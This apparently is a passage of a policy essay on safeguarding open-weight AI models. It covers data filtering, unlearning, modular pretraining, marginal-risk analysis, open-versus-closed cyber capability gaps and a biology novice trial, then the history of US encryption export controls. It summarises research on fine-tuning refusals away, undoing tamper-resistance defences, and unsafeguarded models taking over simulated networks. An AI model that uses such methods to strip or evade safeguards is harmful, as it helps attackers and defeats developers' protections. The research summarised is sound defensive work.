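In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested how long such ignorance lasts, using biology as their example. They designed a filter with two steps. First, a program approved any document containing fewer than two terms from a list that included "pathogen", which cleared about 92 per cent of the documents. A small language model, trained partly on examples that experts had labelled, could then read the rest and pick out those about dangerous biology, using less than 1 per cent of the computing needed to train the main model. For most of the training, though, the researchers used the list alone and threw out every document it flagged, including many harmless ones.

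Researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered data and one on the unfiltered data. They tested the models with multiple-choice questions on biology that overlaps with weapons research but is not itself dangerous. Always choosing the longest answer would have scored 46 per cent on the original test, compared with 25 per cent for guessing, so the researchers removed the questions that models could answer from the options alone. The models trained on filtered data knew much less about the risky subjects, and on a harder version of the test they did no better than chance. They showed no loss of general ability.

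The researchers next tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed by fine-tuning them for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of related scientific text. The filtering held up, even though this was more than ten times as much retraining as earlier defences had withstood.

That is a large improvement on a low standard. O'Brien and colleagues concede that an attacker who can run a hundred training steps can cheaply run thousands, and Casper and colleagues think that even thousands may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The greater obstacle may be finding good training material. The harmless texts and questions used in the experiment cost more than $200,000 to make, and dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. If so, filtering protects best against people without expert help, who would also gain most from a model that already had the knowledge, and less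 against a state weapons programme, which has its own experts.

A filtered model can also use information that someone gives it. When the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models answered well. O'Brien and colleagues argue that a person who can find the passage can read it without a model. But human experts search for and interpret technical material better than novices do, and the same may be true of models with expertise. Casper and colleagues knew of no test of this in large models.

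Filtering also works better against some dangers than others. It seems to work for scientific knowledge, which a model picks up from a fairly small set of documents, but not for toxic language, which requires no special knowledge. Filtering is difficult in computer security because a model that knows nothing about how attackers break into systems would be little use to the people defending those systems.

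Nobody has shown publicly that data filtering works on the largest models. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes a more precise filter, which removes individual tokens instead of whole documents. The filter worked better as models grew, but the experiments stopped at about 7 billion parameters. Kimi K3 has 400 times as many, and a model that large might learn a dangerous skill from the few passages the filter misses.

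### Training a model to resist tampering

Developers can also try to protect a model that has already learned dangerous information. Some simulate an attacker's retraining during training and adjust the weights so that real retraining will have less effect. Others use *unlearning*, which is meant to erase or scramble the model's knowledge of a subject.

Developers of these defences often report strong resistance. But Casper and colleagues found that when other researchers attacked the same kinds of defence, the best lasted only several hundred steps of retraining. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) put a range of defences through a common set of tests. None withstood full-strength attacks, and some had made the model much less capable. Most of the models were small, and the tests did not include data filtering, so the result is not evidence against that method.

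Training a finished model probably hides knowledge more often than it removes it, but it can still add to the protection that filtering gives. O'Brien and colleagues combined their filter with *circuit breaking*, which disrupts the model's internal processing of a chosen subject. The filtered model freely used passages that testers supplied, while the model with both protections resisted using them. However, no model they tested withstood an attacker who both retrained it and supplied the passages.

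### Putting dangerous knowledge in a removable part

Filtering forces a developer to choose between a model that can help a vaccine laboratory and one that is safe to publish, or to pay for two training runs. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, tried to get both models from one run. Most of the team works at AE Studio, and two members are at Anthropic.

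They add small modules beside the main part, or *core*, of each layer of the model. One module is for virology, another for cybersecurity, and so on. The output of the layer is a sum:

output = core + m₁ × virology + m₂ × cybersecurity + m₃ × nuclear physics + …

Each m is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off. Training on text labelled as virology always changes the virology module but changes the core only some of the time (about half, in the main experiment). The specialised knowledge therefore collects mostly in the module, which a developer can delete before publishing the weights.

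The researchers first tried this on children's stories, treating a few topics, such as alien encounters, as if they were dangerous. They then trained a model with 800 million parameters on general text, papers on virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics, and code in a rare programming language. Deleting a module worked about as well as filtering its subject out of the training data, and the model resisted relearning the subject about as well, so one training run replaced five.

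The method did better than filtering when labels were missing, as many would be in a real dataset. The researchers labelled only half of the data and measured how well each model predicted text on the forbidden subjects. The filtered model did as well as an ordinary model 85 per cent of the way through training, while the modular model with its modules deleted matched one only 60 per cent of the way through. The researchers think that once a module has specialised in virology, it also absorbs most of what the model learns from unlabelled virology papers. Much of the skill of predicting a scientific paper is ordinary English, so the 60 per cent figure doesn't mean that the model kept most of its virology.

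The evidence that the deletion lasts is weaker than the evidence for filtering. Roland and colleagues tried to restore the lost knowledge with about half a million tokens of text, roughly one six-hundredth of what O'Brien and colleagues used. Roland's team expects an attacker with much more data to recover part of it. Their largest model had 5 billion parameters, and they don't know whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a model into a chatbot. They measured how well models predict text, which only indirectly indicates whether a model could help someone do harm.

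A developer that plans to publish its only version of a model gains less from modules, because careful filtering would do much the same job. The method is most useful to a company that wants to sell the full model to vetted customers and publish a reduced one, but it must also guard the full version. If someone leaks that version, as happened with Meta's first LLaMA model, deleting the modules from the public copy will have achieved little. Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, has a commercial interest in this arrangement, and Dario Amodei called the research promising in his July post for the company.

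Neither method helps a developer that has already trained its model on unfiltered data. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes a way to convert a finished mixture-of-experts model, the design that K3 uses. The developer adds new parts to the model, moves the hazardous knowledge into them, and removes them before release. Some of that knowledge remains in the model, so the developer finishes with a light round of unlearning, a type of fix that outside testers have repeatedly undone.

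### What anyone can do after release

Hugging Face can remove a model that breaks its content policies, which makes new copies harder to find. Casper and colleagues write that model-hosting sites struggle to spot offending models reliably, because they host so many and testing each one for hidden abilities takes a lot of computing power.

Tracing could narrow the search. Researchers can compare the weights of two models and judge whether one descends from the other. Each comparison takes little compute, but mapping all of Hugging Face would take millions of them. A site could instead compare each new upload with the few open models capable enough to worry about. This check would still miss a model trained on another's outputs, and might miss a blend of several models. Developers can also hide an identifying mark in the weights, but ordinary changes such as compression and fine-tuning can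 make existing marks undetectable. Tracing also can't reveal who is using a model or what for.

Tse and colleagues suggest that developers monitor the use of downloaded models indirectly. A developer that also sells its model through an API, as Z.ai does, can watch for abuse there and infer what people may be doing with downloaded copies. It can also study the altered versions that people publish and share incident reports with other companies. These methods would not detect a criminal who keeps an altered model on a private server, but they might reveal a common form of misuse early enough to warn the likely victims.

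### What researchers have yet to solve

Casper and colleagues list sixteen open problems, grouped by stage of a model's life.

| Stage | Open problems |
|---|---|
| Training data | Which harms filtering prevents; how to filter many languages, images and larger datasets; which dangerous abilities a model can develop from harmless data |
| Training methods | How to make unlearning withstand retraining; how to give a model false beliefs about dangerous procedures without side effects; how to stop it using dangerous information that it looks up |
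| Testing | How to make tests comparable; which alterations reveal the worst a model could do; how to find the strongest attacks and defences without trying everything; how to test thousands of altered models |
| Staged access | Whether a developer can safely keep part of a model on its own servers; how to make that fast enough; whether special hardware or encryption could limit use |
| Tracing | How to make marks that survive alteration; how to work out the ancestry of models on a large scale; whether developers can affordably prove how they trained a model |

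They also checked the ten most downloaded model families released between January and mid-October 2025 and found that six came with at least a brief account of filtering or selecting data for safety. No developer reported training against tampering, staged release or tracing, and only OpenAI had published tests of what an attacker could turn its model into. Developers may have done more than they reported, and Z.ai has since released GLM-5.3 in stages. But a company that publishes weights gets little commercial benefit from strong safeguards, since many customers never test them and competitors can ignore them.

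The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is cautious about these techniques. Major developers have begun to use them, but there is still a key gap in the evidence on whether they prevent misuse in the real world, partly because testers can't yet reliably measure how robust a safeguard is. Özcan and colleagues agree that the current methods are flawed but think it is far too early to dismiss them. Progress since 2025 supports their view on filtering, but much less so on training against tampering.

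### What would show that a safeguard lasts

A safeguard lasts if getting round it costs an attacker about as much as building the dangerous ability without the model. Suppose an unprotected model scores 70 per cent on a test of dangerous knowledge, where guessing would score 25, and a protected version scores 27. An independent team then attacks the protected version with budgets of $1,000, $10,000 and $100,000. If the team can raise the score to 65 per cent for $1,000, the safeguard has failed. If the score is still near 30 after the team spends $100,000, the safeguard would stop most individuals, though perhaps not a government.

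The team should also attack an older open model that has no such protection. If it can bring that model to 65 per cent for $1,000, the new safeguard makes little difference, because attackers will use the older model. A high score on a quiz doesn't prove that a model can guide someone through laboratory work, so the team would also need to test practical tasks, under strict security. The protected model should be close to the frontier in size and still be good at everything else.

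No published result meets this standard. *Deep Ignorance* comes closest because it used several kinds of attack, a large retraining budget and an unfiltered model for comparison, but its models were small and did not withstand the combined attack. Even a good result would show only that the attacks people tried had failed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists estimating a model's worst behaviour under realistic tampering among the problems that researchers don't know how to solve rigorously.

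A published model's safeguards must also withstand attacks that nobody has invented yet. Researchers can partly test this by attacking old safeguards with new methods. O'Brien and colleagues published their filtered models, so other teams can repeat the attacks every year and see how long the filtering remains effective.

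## What open models add for attackers and for defenders

An attacker who strips the safeguards from an open model gains little if the same help is already available elsewhere. Researchers therefore try to estimate the *marginal risk* of a release, meaning the risk it adds beyond that of existing tools. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes a six-step method for doing this. Some of the 25 researchers who wrote it worked for organisations that publish or promote open models, including Meta, Hugging Face and the Open Source Initiative, but the method can produce evidence against openness as well as for it.

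### Estimating marginal risk

One of their cases is a criminal who uses a model to search software for flaws. An analyst would work through it like this:

1. *Threat.* Say who the attacker is and what resources he has. A lone hacker and a government's spies would use a model differently.
2. *Existing risk.* Estimate the harm such people already do without open models. Programs that search for flaws automatically have existed for many years, and an attacker needs to find only one flaw.
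3. *Existing defences.* Companies run the same programs on their own software, reward outsiders who report flaws, and add layers of protection so that one flaw doesn't expose everything.
4. *What the release adds.* In early 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that criminals had succeeded in finding flaws this way with open models. A closed developer can watch its customers, but it would struggle to tell a criminal's search from a security team's.
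5. *Ease of defending.* Security teams can use the same models, and they have better access to their own systems than an outsider does.
6. *Assumptions.* The analysis takes for granted that defenders keep better access to the best tools, that they invest in using them, and that more capable models won't change the balance dramatically.

Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low in this case. Following the same steps, they reached the opposite judgement about sexual images of real people made without their consent. People had long made such images with photo-editing software, but an open image model fine-tuned for the purpose lets an unskilled person make them on a laptop or even a phone. The harm was already happening, and nobody could recall the models. Casper and colleagues add that altered open models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual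 abuse.

The marginal risk of releasing an open model depends on what attackers could do without it and how quickly defenders adopt it. Suppose criminals would break into 100 companies a year without the model and 120 with it, but defenders using the same model would prevent 15 of those attacks. The release then adds 5 break-ins a year. If defenders take six months to adopt the model, it adds 12.5 in the first year. If criminals would have broken into 104 companies anyway by tricking closed models into helping them, the release adds 1 a year in the long run.

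Kapoor and colleagues examined seven studies of misuse, from phishing to bioweapons, and found that six had incomplete analyses of marginal risk. In a summary for Stanford's AI institute, HAI, they call an MIT study that lacked such an analysis "a cautionary tale".

They also acknowledge that the method doesn't weigh a release's benefits against its risks and can't count dangers that nobody has thought of. Its first step is also harder than it looks. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, Zhang (2026) found that developers often leave their assumptions about attackers unstated. Zhang proposes describing each attacker by technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, equipment, money and time. A model that doesn't help a state laboratory might still help a graduate student a great deal.

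### How far open models trail closed ones

If closed models can already do what a new open model can, releasing the open model mainly gives attackers a version without effective safeguards. Defenders can prepare during the time it takes open models to catch up.

Epoch AI measured how long open models take to match closed ones, using an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open model available and found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The delay averaged four months. This rule favours open models, because it treats one as level if it beats the closed model in at least 5 per cent of simulated re-samplings of the scores. When Epoch required the open model to score higher outright, the average rose to six months. Kimi K2.6, an open model from April 2026, scored 151.6, between GPT-5 from August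 2025 (150) and Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025 (153.5).

The stricter figure is probably more realistic. Epoch found an average gap of 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Epoch also gives two reasons its method may understate the gap. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more to the public ones, and developers of closed models sometimes hold back their best models.

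The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models' computer security skills separately for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. It gave models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. The tasks ranged from ones a data analyst might solve to ones that usually require ten years' experience. AISI also ran the models on simulated company networks. One of these, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps to complete, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

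| Measure | Open model | Comparable closed models | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general ability | Best available each day | Best closed model at an earlier date | 4 months, or 6 under the stricter rule |
| AISI, short security tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

In 2025, AISI's internal tests put the delay for open models at six to ten months. AISI considers its result from the simulated networks weaker evidence because it had only a few of them. Barry's later Epoch analysis, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 was about as far behind on a security index as GLM-5.2 had been on AISI's networks. The data don't yet show whether the gap is closing steadily.

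General benchmarks can be a poor guide to a model's security capabilities. Kimi K3 came close to the best closed models on a general index in July, but NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) shows a much larger gap in security. One benchmark measures how far a model can get in turning a known browser flaw into a working attack. K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent, according to TechInformed, while The Decoder gives an average of 76.2 per cent for the leading American models. K3 took none of the 41 flaws to the final stage, which the best closed models reached on about 20.

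K3's safeguards did nothing to stop it from completing an attack on a simulated network, though the network had no defenders and was deliberately built with a way in.

Open models can also help attackers by being cheap. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task and DeepSeek's open V4-Pro cost $0.28. A criminal with $1,000 could attempt 80 such tasks on the first model and about 3,600 on the second. These are the developers' prices for access, so a criminal who pays them still depends on a company that could cut him off. He could avoid that risk by running V4-Pro himself, but he would have to buy or rent the hardware.

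### What defenders can do in four to seven months

If open models take seven months rather than four to match closed ones, software companies can have enough time to fix flaws before criminals use those models to exploit them. Suppose a company uses a new closed model to find flaws in its software, takes 60 days to write and test the repairs, and its customers take another 90 days to install them. The customers are protected after five months. Criminals would have a month to exploit the flaws if an equally capable open model appeared after four months, but no time if it appeared after seven.

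The delay helps only organisations that can use the closed model or whose suppliers do, so a hospital with neither gains no time. Some precautions work without AI, however. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* lists the advice of Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. He wants organisations to repair flaws within hours instead of days, disconnect systems that don't need the internet, and take old equipment offline if nobody can update it. He admits that none of this is new, and organisations that haven't followed this advice for years may not do so in another few months.

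Haigh was responding to a test that shows what open models might be able to do next. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder network with stronger protections and no deliberate route in. The two OpenAI models, running without their safeguards, took control of it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

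OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. If open models stayed four to seven months behind, an open model of similar ability would appear between January and April 2027. But AISI warned in July that its measurements don't predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that closed models made in April. K3's results on browser flaws are also a reason to expect a longer wait.

The December test was also easier for the models than a real attack would be. The network had automatic protection but no staff watching for intruders, and a mistake in its setup gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Haigh said the result is not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. He also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, so organisations without such a team have more reason to worry.

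### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on whether AI helps beginners more than an internet search does. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, who worked alone for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with the companies' safety filters switched off, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a participant was in.

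Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five without it (6.6 per cent) completed the three central tasks. AI users succeeded somewhat more often at growing cells (69 per cent against 55) and tended to succeed sooner. They also got further through almost every stage of the work. Pooling the results from all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may also have reduced the chance of success. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

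The result is reassuring about novices who used the models of mid-2025, though less so than it appears from the headline figures. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. Because so few people in either group succeeded, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It is therefore good evidence against an enormous effect but only weak evidence against a moderate one.

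The trial is even weaker evidence about 2026 models. It used closed models, but with their filters off, these are a reasonable stand-in for open models of the same ability. The open model Kimi K2.5 had passed OpenAI's o3, one of the trial's main models, on Epoch's index by the end of January 2026. So the trial gives a rough idea of what an open model might have added for novices early that year, assuming that general ability is a fair guide to ability in biology. By June, though, GLM-5.2 matched considerably newer closed models on AISI's security tasks.

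Other evidence suggests that models' knowledge of biology has improved. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found in December 2025 that models outperformed experts with doctorates on open-ended questions and on diagnosing laboratory problems. Zhang reports that in February 2026 Anthropic couldn't confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help a state programme with moderate resources to develop weapons of mass destruction. Neither finding measures what a novice could do in a laboratory, where Hong and colleagues found that models with strong test scores gave little practical help.

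The trial's design could bias the result in either direction. Participants had four hours of training in AI use, and 40 per cent of the AI group never showed a model a photograph of their work, so people with more practice might have gained more. But the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

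### OpenAI's attempt to make its own model dangerous

A developer can look for the worst case by attacking its own model before anyone else does. Before publishing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI altered a copy to make it as dangerous as possible. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker with strong technical skills and a budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch.

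The OpenAI team first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests until it almost never refused them. This didn't reduce its general ability. They then trained one version on biology, with access to a web browser, and another on computer-security competitions. They kept the altered copies private.

They compared the results with two baselines. The first was a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that does not refuse harmful requests. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below the "High" level in its safety rules. In biology, a model at that level could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by a point on one biology test and did worse on the others. It also did worse than o3 in security, and worse than human experts at correcting faulty laboratory instructions. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) records that the company's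 safety advisers accepted that the model had not reached "High" in either field.

The second baseline was the best open models of the time, from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. On most biology tests, at least one of them already scored about as well as gpt-oss. The altered version of gpt-oss was generally the strongest, and in tests run with the non-profit SecureBio it scored 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek's R1. Wallace and colleagues concluded that publication might add a small amount of biological risk, and OpenAI published the model.

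This is a stronger test than checking whether a model refuses harmful requests, because an attacker can train refusals away. But OpenAI was judging its own product, and it didn't alter the rival models. If it had, they would probably have scored higher, so gpt-oss would have appeared to add even less, and open models as a whole would have looked more dangerous. The comparison is therefore a fair test of one release, but it doesn't establish whether the models already available were safe.

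Estimates of what open models add also go out of date quickly. On Epoch's general index, gpt-oss scored 140.8 in August 2025, and Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 eight months later. If five successive open models each scored 4 points above the last on a given test, every developer could call its own addition small, but the fifth model would score 20 points above the starting point. This is the kind of accumulating risk that Tse and colleagues warn about.

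### The Hugging Face investigation

The best-documented case of an open model helping defenders is Hugging Face's investigation of the July 2026 attack. Its engineers turned to GLM-5.2 after Claude refused much of the work. They used a version that Nvidia had compressed to run faster, according to Brookings, and it helped them work out how the intruders got in.

The open model added nothing to the attack, because the intruders were OpenAI's closed models. It helped the defence, and the engineers didn't have to send the evidence from their systems to an outside company.

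But GLM-5.2, which the engineers used to study an attack, was also the most capable open model at carrying out attacks that AISI had tested up to then. AISI reported that safeguards had barely hindered its tests of open models, and a criminal could have downloaded the same file in June. Judging whether the release did more good than harm would require counting the attacks it made possible as well as those it helped to resolve, but criminals don't publish accounts of their methods.

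### Two claims about attack and defence

The July letter's signatories think that access to capable models helps defenders, while Amodei thinks that attackers may gain more, especially in biology. The Hugging Face case supports the signatories, but only for computer security. In the same field, Kapoor and colleagues report that language models have improved a tool that searches software for flaws, and that Google has used them to explain suspicious files. These examples show that AI helps defenders, but a closed model might have worked as well, whereas at Hugging Face the defenders benefited because the model was open.

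Zhang explains why attackers could still gain more than defenders, even in security. An attacker whose tool fails nine times out of ten can try again, but a power company can't let such an unreliable tool change the software that runs its grid. The organisations most likely to be attacked may therefore be the slowest to use AI for defence. Zhang also cites an early poll suggesting that experts increasingly think AI favours attackers, at least in the short term. The December test challenges Kapoor and colleagues' assumption that better models won't dramatically change the balance between attack and defence, but it doesn't disprove it, because nobody was defending the network.

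The security results provide little evidence for or against Amodei's claim, which has two parts. The first is that AI helps people make biological weapons. Hong and colleagues and OpenAI both tested this and found modest effects in 2025, but later findings from AISI and Anthropic are less reassuring. The second is that defenders would need years to respond. None of these experiments tested that, and it depends less on AI than on how long it takes to test a vaccine and make enough for everyone. A model that designed a vaccine in a day would shorten only the design step.

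The letter's claim could be true of software and Amodei's true of viruses, and the two sides would still disagree about publishing a model that is good at both, because its developer can't release the weights to security teams alone. Filtering biology out of the training data might produce a model that is good at software but not at viruses, if filtering works on models that large.

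## How licensing treated encryption, hacking tools and gun files

Long before AI model weights became a concern, governments had to decide who could have software that can both protect and harm people. Encryption can hide a hospital's records or a spy's messages, and a company can test its defences with the same hacking tools that a thief uses to break in. The US government tried to control both kinds of software, and later the files for printing guns, through export licences, which it had designed for physical goods such as tanks and radar.

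### How an export licence works

The United States has two main export control lists. The State Department's Munitions List covers weapons and other military items, and the Commerce Department's Commerce Control List covers dual-use items. Every entry on the Commerce list has a classification number, such as 5D002 for encryption software. The 5 is the category that includes information security, and the D stands for software. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, explained in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that exporters can use the number to look up why the government controls an item, which affects how strict the rules are.

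The exporter then checks the destination, because she may need a licence to send a program to China but not to Britain. Some sales qualify for a *licence exception*, a standing permission for particular customers or uses. If no exception covers the sale, she applies for a licence, and officials approve the sale, refuse it or attach conditions. Showing technology to a foreign colleague in California can also count as an export.

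Many countries keep similar lists because 42 of them, including the United States, Russia and most of Europe, agree on common entries through the Wassenaar Arrangement, which dates from 1996. The arrangement is not a treaty, and each government writes its own rules and decides its own licence applications. China is not a member.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 734.7 Published*, software generally falls outside the Commerce Department's export controls once anyone can obtain it and pass it on freely, and posting it on a public website is enough. Oddly, an engineer may need a licence to email a controlled program to one customer in Beijing but usually doesn't need one to post it for the whole world. The exemption exists partly because a licence can't keep secret what anyone can download, and partly because American courts distrust laws that make people ask permission to publish.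 The regulation excludes only some encryption software and some gun files from the exemption.

### The book and the disk

For most of history, governments and armies did nearly all the work on encryption. The US government put encryption on the Munitions List because it wanted to keep reading foreign communications, and left it there after civilians began to need it.

In 1991 the American programmer Philip Zimmermann wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), which let ordinary people encrypt their messages. It soon appeared on the internet, where foreigners could copy it. Federal prosecutors began investigating Zimmermann in 1993, although he said that other people had posted it. He faced up to 51 months in prison. The prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 without saying why, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Software Writer Won't Be Prosecuted*. One of them, William Keane, warned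 people against "concluding the Internet is now free for export" (McCullagh, 1996), and programmers still didn't know whether posting a program online counted as exporting it.

The engineer Phil Karn wanted to show that the rules made no sense. In February 1994 he asked the State Department whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by the security expert Bruce Schneier, who later argued for publicly built AI. The book prints the source code of several encryption programs. The department said it had no jurisdiction over the book. A week later Karn asked about a disk containing the same code, and the department classified the disk as a munition.

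Karn sued and lost. In *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that Congress had barred judges from reviewing what belongs on the Munitions List. Judge Charles Richey assumed for the sake of argument that source code is speech, but he thought the government was restricting the disk because of what people could do with it, not because of any idea it expressed. The restriction therefore only had to serve an important interest and go no further than necessary, a fairly lenient test that the Supreme Court had devised in the case of a man who burned his draft card. Karn conceded that using the code from the book took more time and effort than using the disk, and the judge considered that enough reason to treat them differently.

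Karn's best argument was that the disk added almost no marginal risk, because people abroad could already get the same algorithms. The judge declined to consider it, writing, "The Court will not scrutinize the President's foreign policy decision." He did observe that there would be more encryption products abroad without the restriction. That is true, but it doesn't show that the restriction kept encryption from any spy who wanted it.

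In 1997, European volunteers managed to rebuild PGP by scanning more than 6,000 printed pages of its source code, which the publisher had legally exported.

In November 1996 President Clinton moved encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce list, except for products designed for military use. His reasons were that people now used encryption widely to protect their privacy and that the market mattered to American companies (White House, 1996). But the Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996) placed new controls on the same software, and the Justice Department joined the agencies that reviewed licence applications. Commerce usually exempted software that was already public or that foreigners could get elsewhere, but it didn't extend either exemption to encryption. A programmer who posted encryption code online had to get a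 licence or keep foreigners from downloading it. Karn (2000), in *The Applied Cryptography Case*, complained that he still couldn't export his disk, although the code on it had been on foreign websites for years.

### Bernstein and Junger

As a graduate student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein noticed that the rules covered encryption but not *hash functions*, which turn a file of any length into a short fingerprint. He wrote a program called Snuffle that could turn a hash function into an encryption system, partly to show that the distinction was absurd. The State Department told him he needed a licence to publish the program, a set of instructions in English, or his academic paper. It dropped its objection to the paper after he sued.

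In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), two of the three Ninth Circuit judges sided with Bernstein. Judge Betty Fletcher reasoned that programmers write source code for other people to read, and that cryptographers use it much as mathematicians use equations. If mathematicians needed a licence to publish equations, she argued, nobody would doubt that the law restricted speech. The government said that source code also controls a computer, but Fletcher thought this didn't remove its protection as speech. If it did, she wrote, the Supreme Court would have begun its case on draft-card burning by asking whether the flames had kept the man warm.

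Fletcher objected most to how the licensing worked. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they judged that an export was inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. They had 90 days to decide, but no deadline applied once they had referred an application to the president, and applicants couldn't challenge a refusal in court. Fletcher stressed that her ruling was narrow. It didn't hold that all software is speech, and it left open the status of *object code*, the ones and zeros that a computer executes directly. Judge Thomas Nelson dissented, arguing that most people who want encryption code want it to keep their messages secret, not for the ideas in it. He thought exporting it was more like shipping a tool than handing out leaflets.

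Bernstein's famous victory isn't a binding precedent. According to the IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*, the court withdrew the opinion later in 1999 so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government loosened its rules before any rehearing took place.

The Sixth Circuit's ruling in April 2000 lasted longer. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work. Commerce told him he could export a printed chapter containing such code, but not the electronic version. The court held that the First Amendment protects source code, comparing it to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate. It also accepted that national security can outweigh the interest in protected speech, and sent the case back without deciding whether it did. To defend its rule, the government would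 have to show that the harms were "real, not merely conjectural" and that the rule would directly reduce them. This test is much closer to a marginal-risk analysis than anything Judge Richey was willing to do.

### From a licence to an email

By then Commerce had given way on public source code. *Revisions to Encryption Items* (Bureau of Export Administration, 2000) let programmers post such code without review if they sent the bureau a copy or the web address by the time they posted it. They had to do this only once, and they didn't have to check who downloaded the code. They still couldn't knowingly send it to a country under embargo, such as Iran, but posting it where someone there might find it didn't count as knowingly sending it. The rule also let companies sell finished encryption products to most private customers abroad after a technical review, and let foreign employees in the United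 States work on encryption without a licence. Karn agreed to drop his case because he now had nearly everything he had asked for.

In 2021 the government also stopped requiring most of the emails. According to the law firm Wiley's *Commerce Eases Encryption Export Controls Reporting Requirements*, people who publish source code must now send a notice only if the code uses non-standard cryptography, which generally means secret methods that no recognised standards body has approved. JD Supra reports that Commerce expected the changes to cut notices by 80 per cent. The remaining notices serve a purpose, since intelligence agencies already understand the standard methods and might want warning of unfamiliar ones.

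The controls did a good deal of harm while they lasted. For much of the 1990s American companies could easily export only products with short keys, typically 40 bits. A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values:

2⁴⁰ ≈ 1.1 trillion

A computer that tests a billion keys a second would try every 40-bit key in about 18 minutes. With a 128-bit key, the same computer would need about 10²² years. In 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, broke a 40-bit message from Netscape's web browser in eight days, using spare time on other people's workstations. Foreign customers were therefore buying encryption that a student could break. In 2015, after the rules that had produced the weak keys had ended, researchers found that many websites still accepted them and that an attacker could trick some browsers into using them.

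The controls didn't stop anyone who went looking for PGP, but they probably delayed strong encryption in ordinary products by several years, because large companies such as Netscape and Microsoft obeyed them. Most people, including many whom intelligence agencies wanted to watch, used whatever came with their computers. Nobody outside the agencies can say how much intelligence the delay produced, so nobody can say with confidence whether it justified the harm.

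### Hacking tools

After the Arab uprisings of 2011, journalists and activists found that European companies had sold surveillance tools to governments that used them against dissidents. In December 2013 the Wassenaar members added tools for *intrusion software* to their common list. They defined intrusion software as software that evades a device's monitoring or defeats its protections, and then either extracts data or makes a program follow an outsider's instructions.

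The members put controls on the systems that create, deliver or operate intrusion software, and on the technical information for developing it. They had in mind products like FinFisher, which lets a police force infect a suspect's phone and read its contents from a control panel. They didn't control the intrusion software itself, partly to spare travellers who unknowingly carried it on an infected laptop.

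Security researchers also write programs that defeat a device's protections, to prove that a flaw is serious. In May 2015 the Commerce Department proposed rules that would have required a licence to export such tools to any country except Canada. Officials would by default have refused licences for tools with *zero-day* capabilities, meaning the ability to exploit flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about.

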